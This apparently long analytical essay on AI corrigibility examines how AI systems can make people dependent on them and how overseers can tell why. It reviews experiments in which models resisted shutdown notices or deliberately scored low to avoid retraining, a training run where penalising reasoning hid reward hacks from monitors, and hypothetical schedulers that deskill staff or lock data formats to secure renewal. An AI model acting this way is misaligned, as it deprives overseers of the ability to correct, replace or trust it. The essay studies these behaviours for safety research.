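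The complaint seems overstated, at least for caution. Designers need to know only whether people would be below the neutral level after a shutdown, not everything people value. At the hospital, unfilled shifts and cancelled operations during a trial shutdown would be good evidence, even if nobody could say exactly how bad each cancellation was. Vigilance is more demanding, because it requires comparing shutdown with everything the AI might go on to do.

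Some useful systems may be unable to meet the condition. Carey and Everitt mention an AI in charge of an electricity network, which could be dangerous to cut off. They write that shutdown would ideally mean that the AI stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to its user. Whether a system passes then depends on which kind of shutdown is tested. A grid controller could fail if it were cut off without warning, since that might cause a blackout, but pass if it had an hour to hand over to trained operators, since that might cause no harm.

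Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, build this idea into their model. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that an AI can't leave once it enters them, and they suggest that designers could meet the caution requirement by counting only harmless shutdowns as safe. One of their measures is the average time the AI takes to reach such a state. If this measure were applied to dependence, damage to the fallback would show up as a longer delay. A grid controller with trained operators standing by could reach a safe state in an hour. If the operators had all left, it might take two years to train new ones, and people would have to put up with any harm the AI was doing in the meantime.

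Even a slow handover won't help if no human team can balance the grid, perhaps because the network now has so many small solar and wind generators that only an AI can respond quickly enough. Caution would then rule out the controller, even if it made everyone much better off. People already accept some vital technology that they can't safely switch off, such as pacemakers, and they might sensibly accept a grid controller if the alternative was frequent blackouts. This counts against the possible objection that nobody should build such systems.

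Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem leaves room for such cases. It applies only in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different ones. A grid controller, for example, might have to be safe to switch off in mild weather but not during a winter peak. This works only if the AI cannot create the circumstances that exempt it. If the rule exempted any AI whose shutdown would be dangerous, the year 3 scheduler would have become exempt by letting the clerks go.

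### Impact measures as a substitute for caution

Carey and Everitt suggest that designers could approximate caution without knowing exactly what people value, by using impact measures. These are penalties that encourage an AI to choose actions whose effects are small or reversible. In one of them, attainable utility preservation, designers give the AI a list of extra goals unrelated to its task and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. The AI maximises

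task score − λ × average size of the change in its ability to achieve each extra goal

where the change is measured against doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that doing all the work itself scores 100 and changes the average by 0.4, while training the staff scores 90 and changes nothing. The AI will train the staff if λ is above 25.

Caution requires considering how people would manage without the AI, but the measure covers only what the AI itself could achieve. If one of the extra goals is to have a rota ready by Friday, the AI can achieve it just as well after the clerks have lost their skills, so the measure doesn't register their loss. Designers would need to include goals that depend on people, such as having the clerks produce a rota by hand. Even then, averaging across goals makes the effect smaller. If the AI's ability to achieve that goal falls by 8 and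 its ability to achieve nine others is unchanged, the average change is only 0.8.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a related method, which rewards an AI for leaving future tasks achievable. The method picks a possible future task at random and gives a reward that shrinks with the time the AI would need to complete it. If the reward falls by 5% a month and the task is to have the clerks draw up a rota by hand, the AI gets a reward of 1 if the clerks are ready now and about 0.54 if they need a year's retraining.

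On its own, this reward could encourage the AI to interfere. For example, if a clerk's retirement would make the future task harder, the AI would have a reason to talk her out of retiring. The method therefore includes a baseline policy, which represents what would happen by default, so that the AI isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Caution has no such correction, so if the hospital's fallback declined only because clerks retired, an AI could fail to be cautious despite having no measured impact.

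Measuring an AI's side effects requires a baseline to compare the world with, and the choice of baseline matters. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) examines two common options. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had never acted. An AI penalized for departing from this baseline has a reason to undo its effects once it has collected its reward. For example, it might clear a hospital's waiting list and then cancel appointments until the list was as long as before. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem by using the world as it would be if the AI stopped acting now.

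For dependence, some of this undoing would be welcome. The inaction baseline gives an AI that has deskilled the clerks a reason to retrain them, since doing so would move the world closer to the baseline. The stepwise baseline removes that reason. The 2021 paper accordingly distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting. It also points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. At the hospital in year 3, shifts go unfilled if the scheduler does nothing. A measure that treats doing nothing as neutral would count an ordinary day's scheduling as a large impact, and would discourage the AI from working when the hospital most needed it.

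Later research has refined the penalties but hasn't settled on a baseline suited to dependence. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalises only changes for the worse, so it wouldn't penalise an AI for improving the clerks' skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the AI operates, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. It also lets designers score actions in other ways, in principle including by their effect on the fallback. A guarantee about frequency is less reassuring when a single violation, such as deleting the old software, can do most of the damage.

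Nayebi goes furthest towards combining these ideas. His AI has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and, last, doing its task. He proves that in a single round such an AI satisfies most of the 2015 requirements. To show that it also benefits people, he assumes caution "by design". His version of the condition concerns the value of shutting the AI down immediately, before it has acted. The hospital met that condition on the day it installed the scheduler, because switching it off then would have left the value at 0, and the scheduler's later actions could not change that.

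The low-impact objective, which uses a stepwise baseline, would therefore have to prevent dependence. His examples of extra goals include keeping the off switch within reach and leaving the AI's own values unchanged, and the year 3 hospital would satisfy both. A designer could add preserving the clerks' skills to the list. But because low impact takes priority over the task, the AI would then accept almost any loss of output to avoid a noticeable loss of skill, and might hand every awkward case back to the clerks.

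## Dependence that no one intends

Harmful dependence on AI can develop even when no system aims to cause it. Developers and customers keep the systems that do well and drop the others, and the ones they keep may behave in ways that make people dependent. A rule that depends on finding a motive in each AI would miss these cases, but an outcome-based definition would cover them.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent, which leaves room for such habits, since training can reward behaviour that involves no planning. A video service, for example, might reward its recommender for the time people spend watching. Steering viewers into a long series would increase that time, because people dislike abandoning something they have already put hours into. The recommender would have this incentive even if nothing inside it represented the viewers' reluctance to stop.

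### How training spreads a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever tends to accompany high scores becomes more common too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking when the reward doesn't target the trait that spreads. For a trait that an observer can read off the answers themselves, they show that each training step obeys a simple rule:

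change in the average level of the trait = covariance of the trait with the reweighting

An answer's reweighting is its probability after the step divided by its probability before. Biologists use the same rule, the Price equation, to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next.

Suppose a developer rewards a scheduling AI only for speed. Half its answers are fast and half are slow. One training step multiplies the probability of each fast answer by 1.2 and of each slow answer by 0.8. Since consulting a clerk takes time, the AI keeps the case to itself in 60% of its fast answers but only 20% of its slow ones. The share of cases it keeps is

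before: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

after: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

The clerks get slightly less practice after every such step, although neither the reward nor the AI takes any account of them.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the rule on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but didn't count toward the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait couldn't spread if no answer had it at the start.

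They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Deference was never rewarded directly, but it helped the models earn reward because following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options.

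Neither experiment measured whether people became dependent on anything, but both suggest what a developer could look for. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for predicting how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, based on how common it is beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward. The method's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. A developer could similarly count how often a model takes over work that people need for practice, and check whether those answers score better, before training makes the habit widespread.

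Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It concerns model traits in general, so it bears on dependence only indirectly. But because a trait can be a motive as well as a habit, training can also produce systems that have intentions. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, sufficiently diverse training lets the reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it was rare at first. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current systems, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, increasingly looks as if it comes from a motive to score well.

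A scheduler might therefore keep cases out of habit at first, and a later version might keep them because it has worked out what its developer rewards. An intent-based rule would apply only to the later version, and by then the clerks might already be out of practice.

### When dependence keeps a system in use

Dependence can arise through hitchhiking even if it is of no use to the system. In a market, though, dependence can be useful, because customers who can't do without a product keep buying it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company may train a recommender only on short-term measures, yet repeatedly retrain and adjust it in whatever way brings in more money. This outer loop of adjustments can push the recommender towards long-term manipulation even though no single round of training rewards it.

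Imagine a supplier with 100 hospital customers. Half have a solo version of the scheduler, which does everything itself, and half have a version that shares cases with the clerks. Neither version has a goal beyond the current year's output. Hospitals with the solo version depend on it and renew each year with probability 0.9, while the others renew with probability 0.5. The supplier replaces each lost customer with a new one, which gets a copy of the scheduler used by a randomly chosen hospital that renewed. The ratio of solo schedulers to sharing ones grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 each year. On average, after three years, about 85 of the 100 hospitals have the solo version.

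No scheduler has changed its behaviour or considered its own future. If the clerks were guaranteed to lose their skills under either version, no scheduler would choose differently, so by Ward and colleagues' test none of them intends dependence. But if that guarantee made both versions equally likely to win renewal, the solo version would stop spreading. The solo version therefore spreads because the clerks' dependence helps it win renewal, just as version B of the hospital AI made its staff dependent to win a second year of work.

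Whether this amounts to a purpose depends on what we mean by the word. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, as hearts are there because they pump blood. By that standard, keeping cases from the clerks has the function of securing renewal in this market. It does not have that function in the speed example, where the habit spreads because it goes with fast answers and would spread just as well if clerks never forgot anything.

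Still, a function falls well short of a plan. Bratman's marks of intention include working out the means to an end and adjusting to obstacles, and nobody in this market needs to do either. Suppose administrators everywhere insist on training their clerks, so the chance of renewal falls to 0.5, but one scheduler in a hundred happens to store its data in a format that nothing else can read, which raises its chance to 0.8. The ratio of locked to open schedulers then grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the locked format reaches a majority in about ten years. Version B adopted that format as soon as it saw the option. If no scheduler happened to use such a format, the market would never adopt it, whereas a planner might invent it.

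So overseers have more time to respond to selection than to an AI that plans, and they can use what already exists to predict where selection will lead. But they cannot expect it to stop, and they have no one to confront about it. Inspecting the reasoning of all 100 schedulers would reveal no intent to create dependence.

The supplier may intend the dependence even though no scheduler does. If its managers notice that hospitals renew more often when their clerks are out of practice, and choose versions for that reason, they are using dependence as a means to get renewals. If they notice this but choose versions only for speed, the dependence is a foreseen side effect. Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility, and the same should hold when the system has no intent.

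The managers' intent affects how much we should blame them and how they are likely to react when someone points out the problem, but it isn't needed to produce the result. Managers who renewed contracts and copied successful versions without asking why they succeeded would also end up with about 85 dependent hospitals. Once they know about the problem, they can change what they select for. Carroll and colleagues mention that recommender companies have deliberately shown people less of the angry content and clickbait that their own systems may have learned to promote.

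### What happens to people's skills

The scheduling examples assume that people lose skills when an AI takes over their work. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A doctor who accepted only correct advice could still forget how to manage without it, so making an AI more accurate wouldn't necessarily prevent the loss of skill.

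Colonoscopy provides the most direct measurements. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. The software has no plans and no stake in whether doctors keep their skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

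According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level. The review found no other direct evidence on the question. It notes that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, so changes in the patients, the season or longer trends could explain some of the fall.

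A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a less well-validated measure than the adenoma rate.

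| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software but did not clearly keep the gain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds after the AI was removed were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. That group had also gained well over a year of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss.

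The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without the software. If so, shutting down such a system would be disruptive at first and then steadily less so. This dependence would be much milder than that of the hospital, which no longer has its old software and has lost some of its clerks.

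Randomised experiments have mostly tested whether people acquire a skill, rather than whether they keep one. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

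These results matter most for clerks hired after the hospital adopts the AI, who may never learn to draw up a rota. They also suggest that the way an AI helps can greatly affect how dependent people become, even when the AI has no motive to make them so. Both versions in the Turkish study used the same underlying model, and neither had a motive to make students fail without it.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

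People can also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model in ChatGPT. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu without notice. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around it and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged how strongly people were attached to particular models and said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models they depended on in their work. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

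There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to cause any of this. Its users' attachment still made it harder to switch off, because OpenAI faced complaints and the prospect of lost subscriptions. This pressure delayed the retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it, because most people had moved to newer models by then.

The causes of the attachment are only partly known. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that the subscribers who had wanted GPT-4o back had asked for more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Training can favour such qualities. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the reward that kept flattery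 in check. The update had also looked good in trials with a small number of users.

That is selection of the kind described above, because users' approval determined which behaviour spread and no one was aiming at attachment. But the update was available only briefly, and people were attached to GPT-4o before and long after it. The episode makes it plausible that training on approval contributed to the attachment, but it does not show how much.

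The losses also differed between users. Someone who simply preferred GPT-4o's style lost a benefit, but a user who had let friendships lapse while confiding in it might have been left worse off than before they ever used it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that emotional attachment to AI may displace human relationships, though they say its effect on reliance more generally needs further research.

### Dependence across a whole society

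*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from individual systems to whole societies, and argues that people can lose power even if no AI seeks it. On its account, economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI becomes able to do more of this, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Each company or government that replaces people may be making a sensible choice, and those that hold back lose ground to competitors. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can use the money to influence the rules on its use.

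Dependence can grow across organisations in a way that studying only one of them would miss. The year 3 hospital falls to −8 if its scheduler is switched off. Suppose it would fall only to −2 if nine neighbouring hospitals still had practised clerks to lend. Once all ten have let their clerks go, the neighbours' decisions account for six points of the drop, or two-thirds of a point each. No scheduler intended this, and each contributed so little that an impact measure might miss it.

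Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a distinction, drawn from the International AI Safety Report, between active loss of control, in which an AI works against human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The passive kind can occur when operators still hold the switch but will not use it because they rely too heavily on the system. They also point out that if an organisation lacks proper controls, its AIs can create a hazard even when every one of them works exactly as its developers trained it to.

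Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility seriously but set a demanding standard of proof. Delegating decisions to AI, even on a large scale, does not by itself disempower anyone permanently, because people may keep the authority to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why none of these would offer a realistic way back. In the colonoscopy case, for example, doctors would still have a way back if their skill returned when they practised again.

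### Whether the failure belongs to the AI

A defender of an intent-based definition can accept all this and deny that it has anything to do with corrigibility. The scheduler stops whenever anyone tells it to. It was the administrators who, under pressure from competitors, let the clerks go, kept no backup and bought a system they had no plan for leaving. On this view, calling the scheduler incorrigible makes no more sense than calling electricity incorrigible because a hospital failed to buy a generator. The remedies also lie with institutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts surveyed about AI risks in general judged users and affected people the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on developers and governance bodies.

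The reply works well for the six points that came from neighbouring hospitals, which no change to one scheduler could have prevented, but less well for the clerks' loss of practice. In the same hospital, the careful scheduler, which shared a quarter of the awkward cases, left the fallback at −1 instead of −8. With more determined clerks, even a scheduler that was trying to deskill them left it at 0. The damage depended on both the AI and the institution, so the AI's behaviour mattered even if better administrators would have avoided the damage. Unlike electricity, a scheduler can share out its work, and it can do so in thousands of decisions a year.

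The defender could answer that a careless scheduler is badly designed but still corrigible. This answer is consistent if corrigibility means only tolerating correction, but weaker if it also means assisting correction. It also doesn't show that oversight is intact, because administrators facing a fall to −8 will hesitate to use the switch whether the scheduler, the supplier or they themselves are to blame.

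## How to tell why an AI is creating dependence

A hospital that would fall to −8 without its scheduler would do so whatever the scheduler's motive, so the administrators need other evidence to find out why it kept the clerks' cases. Suspicious behaviour alone isn't enough. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on telling confusion from bad motives, points out that either can lead a model to the same action. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar criticism of tests in which models deleted material that could get them shut down.

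### Making the suspected goal certain

An agent that acts to reach a goal should act differently once the goal is assured. Ward and colleagues built this idea into their behavioural definition of intention, and in 2024 they applied it to systems that are now old. These included agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and kept running right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. An agent trained with coins in many places gave up the run when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin. On ordinary levels, both agents would have run right and reached the coin, just as the two schedulers act alike in identical hospitals.

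Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user help. Another test gave GPT-4 the goal of getting a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but not if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on, so the test can detect intended means as well as intended ends.

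The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, since it stopped helping once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. Either way, the added sentence changed something besides whether the user was certain to know how to make the explosive.

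*Why did my model do that?* investigated several cases of apparent misbehaviour and found that changing a model's prompt was by far the most effective way to check a theory about its motive. It also warned that investigators can struggle to work out what a prompt change has altered.

### The dispute over shutdown notices

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much can depend on this. Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Many models found ways to keep working. In the fullest version of the study (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), which Thorstad reviews, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.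 Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the models seemed to want to survive because they had two instructions and didn't know which took priority. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials in each condition, and counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure.

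| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives during the task | 7% |
| The model also knows in advance that it should comply with such a notice | 84% |
| Its instructions also explain how to comply and put shutdown before everything else | 100% |
| As above, and it learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

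The model's written reasoning supported this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

A commenter objected that this was exactly the reasoning people had worried about. In the commenter's view, the model recognized that staying on would help it with its task, and obeyed the clearer instructions only because it gave them more weight. One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular job is different from a drive to survive that persists across jobs, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a drive. The commenter thought the difference mattered less than it seemed, since an AI that concludes in every task that it should stay on will behave much like one that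 always wants to. The investigator thought it mattered a great deal, because developers can override a motive tied to a particular task by telling the model what takes priority.

Under Ward and colleagues' test, finishing the task was the models' reason for resisting shutdown, because the resistance disappears when they are certain to finish (the last row of the table). Staying on was then a means of finishing, just as resisting shutdown was a means of fetching coffee for the robot. The experiment is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the models kept themselves running by accident. The self-preserving scheduler may likewise want to stay on only to produce good rotas.

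The clearer instructions instead tested how well the model's motive stood up to an order, because they changed which goal it put first but left every outcome as uncertain as before. They also had to name shutdown explicitly. An order to accept shutdown wouldn't obviously stop a scheduler from keeping cases away from the clerks, because doing so wouldn't disobey the order.

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe another apparent case of self-preservation caused by unclear instructions. They told models that they were being assessed for release, and left a document saying that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would be retrained instead. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of trials. In its reasoning, it often quoted a line about wanting to find out whether it could be deployed,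 and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers removed that line and made the intent clearer, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6% to 0%, though outsiders can't read o3's full reasoning to confirm why.

Kroiz and colleagues drew some rules from more than 20 such set-ups that would also apply to a hospital. The instructions should have only one reasonable reading. An AI told both to keep every shift filled and to keep the clerks in practice might skip the training because it thinks shifts come first. The set-up also shouldn't suggest the bad behaviour, for example by including a memo about how hard it is to replace a system that nobody else understands. And it should be realistic enough that the model doesn't treat it as a game.

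### A test for dependence

The administrators could test whether an AI creates dependence to keep itself running by assuring it that its shutdown date cannot change, then seeing whether it still avoids training the staff. Version A of the hospital AI, which counts only this year's output, would still avoid training them. Version B, which has a 0.9 chance of running for a second year if the staff are dependent and a 0.5 chance if they are trained, would lose its reason to keep them dependent.

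Checking only whether the AI changes its behavior once the shutdown date is fixed could still miss its motive. Version B would then be indifferent between training the staff and doing everything itself, so it might not change. An AI with mixed motives might not change either, because it would still have an ordinary reason to avoid training. The administrators would learn more by offering a credit for training, in units of output, and finding the smallest credit the AI would accept. They could do this once with the shutdown date open and again after fixing it at the end of the second year.

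| AI | Credit needed, date open | Credit needed, date fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (training costs it 10 units) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Version B (training costs it nothing) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Mixed motives (as version B, but training cuts output to 90 a year) | 55 | 20 | 35 |

The last column gives a rough measure of how much the wish to stay on contributes. In the bottom row, the AI demands 55 units while the date is open, because doing everything itself is worth 190 and training is worth 135. With two years guaranteed, the values are 200 and 180, so it demands only 20 units, which reflect its ordinary reason for avoiding training. A real language model doesn't state how many units it would take to agree, but the administrators could vary how much they reduce its other work in return for training and record how often it agrees over many trials.

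An AI with good motives could fail this test. Suppose an AI has no wish to stay on but cares how the hospital copes without it. It loses 20 units by training the staff, and 40 if someone switches it off while they are unprepared. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of being switched off, training prevents an expected loss of 4 units, so it needs a credit of 16. If the administrators tell it that it will certainly stop at the end of the second year, training prevents a loss of 40 and it needs no credit. The credit it needs has fallen, as version B's did, but the reason is that it now expects the staff to need their skills.

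The administrators could tell these two apart with a second assurance, that the AI will certainly keep running for as far ahead as it plans. Version B's price would again drop to 0, because the staff's skills still couldn't affect how long it ran. The well-meaning AI's price would rise from 16 to 20, because it would no longer expect anyone to need the training.

The AI also has to believe what it is told. If version B thought there was only an even chance that the promise would hold, it would still want 20 units, and the administrators would measure only half of its motive. They could make the promise more believable by signing a contract, but if the date couldn't change, they couldn't switch off a faulty AI early. As a compromise, they could promise that the staff's skills won't affect any decision about renewal, but keep the power to stop the AI in an emergency.

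The supplier could look for the same pattern without promising anything. If a scheduler hands fewer cases to the clerks in the weeks before each renewal decision, and a copy on a five-year contract doesn't, that suggests the scheduler is trying to get renewed. But if those weeks are also the busiest of the year, saving time would explain the pattern equally well.

No result would rule out every motive. An AI that wants a bigger budget could keep the staff dependent even after its shutdown date was fixed, so the administrators would have to test for that motive separately. If training instilled a habit of keeping cases because dependent customers renewed, no assurance might change the AI's behavior, since it would have no motive for keeping them.

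### More dependence than the work needs

Administrators can also ask whether the AI created more dependence than good service required. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied the human version of this problem in *Management Entrenchment* (1989). In their model, a manager can choose investments that are worth more under him than under any other manager. Shareholders then lose more by replacing him, which makes his job safer and lets him bargain for higher pay and more say over strategy. He therefore puts more into these investments than is best for the shareholders.

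The hospital's scheduler could do something similar by writing special rota rules that only it can run. Suppose that *s* weeks of this work improve the hospital's performance by 6*s* − *s*² points, and that each week lowers its fallback by 2 points because the new rules replace ones the clerks understood. Performance is highest after three weeks, at 9 points. A scheduler that also counts each point of lost fallback as a gain, because it makes replacement harder, will maximise

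6*s* − *s*² + 2*s* = 8*s* − *s*²

and work for four weeks. The fourth week costs the hospital a point of performance and another 2 points of fallback.

A sacrifice of performance is better evidence of why an AI is creating dependence than the dependence itself, because a scheduler that merely ignored the fallback would have stopped after three weeks. The time-saving scheduler left the hospital's fallback 7 points lower than the careful one did, in return for 1 extra point of performance. This suggests that it gave the fallback little weight, but not that it was trying to lower it. Version B adopted an unreadable data format, which is more suspicious because the format reduced its output and had no benefit except making the AI harder to replace.

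Even so, the extra work doesn't prove that the scheduler intends to create dependence. A scheduler that mistakenly thought its rules would bring 8*s* − *s*² points of performance would also work for four weeks. Similarly, a career railway manager may buy too many railways because he overrates what he knows best. The administrators could test for error by showing the scheduler the true figures. If it had made a mistake, it should go back to three weeks, but if it wanted them to lose their fallback, it would still choose four.

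Observing several projects also helps, within limits. Suppose the administrators initially see a 10% chance that the scheduler wants dependence. They expect a scheduler with that motive to overbuild in 90% of projects, and an honest one to do so by mistake in 30%. One overbuilt project raises their estimate to 25%, and three in a row raise it to 75%. But this calculation is only right if an honest scheduler's mistakes are independent. If its training had taught it to overrate complicated rules, it would make the same mistake every time, and three overbuilt projects would be little more evidence of a motive than one.

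A lack of excess doesn't prove that the dependence is a side effect, either. Version B, in its original form, kept the staff dependent without giving up any output. An AI might also hold back because it expected someone to check. The best comparison is often between two options that serve the work equally well but create different amounts of dependence, like the conditional and unconditional versions of the stipend.

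### What the AI writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and if an AI plans to make itself indispensable, the plan might appear in that reasoning. Written reasoning helped both Google DeepMind and Kroiz and colleagues find that apparent self-preservation came from confusion. However, developers can easily make this evidence unreliable.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less common during the run, while signs of hacking in the answers rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.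 In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of signs of hacking is proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen a modest improvement, even though the total had increased.

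A supplier could make the same mistake with dependence. If it saw its scheduling AI write that trained clerks might put the contract at risk, it might be tempted to train the AI not to write such things. The AI could then stop writing them while the clerks kept losing their skills, and the supplier would have lost its best clue to why this was happening.

A model can also mislead without any such pressure. In *Why did my model do that?*, Kroiz and colleagues describe a guessing game in which some models cheat by reading the file that contains the answer. The investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether this cheating was legitimate. It said yes 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct in the same conversation, but never when shown the record outside that conversation. The investigators called this rationalisation. A reader who highlighted the result in a comment doubted that there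 was any fixed fact about the motive, since the model reasoned differently in each context. If the hospital's administrators asked the scheduler why it had kept the clerks' cases, it might give a sincere answer that it had made up afterwards.

### Reading goals from inside the model

If what a model writes is unreliable, researchers can try to read its goals from its internal activity. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in roughly Bratman's sense: states that the model commits to before acting, can carry out in different ways and maintains while it acts. They gave an open-weights coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, programming tasks with two to four listed steps. They could read the next step from 122 of the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

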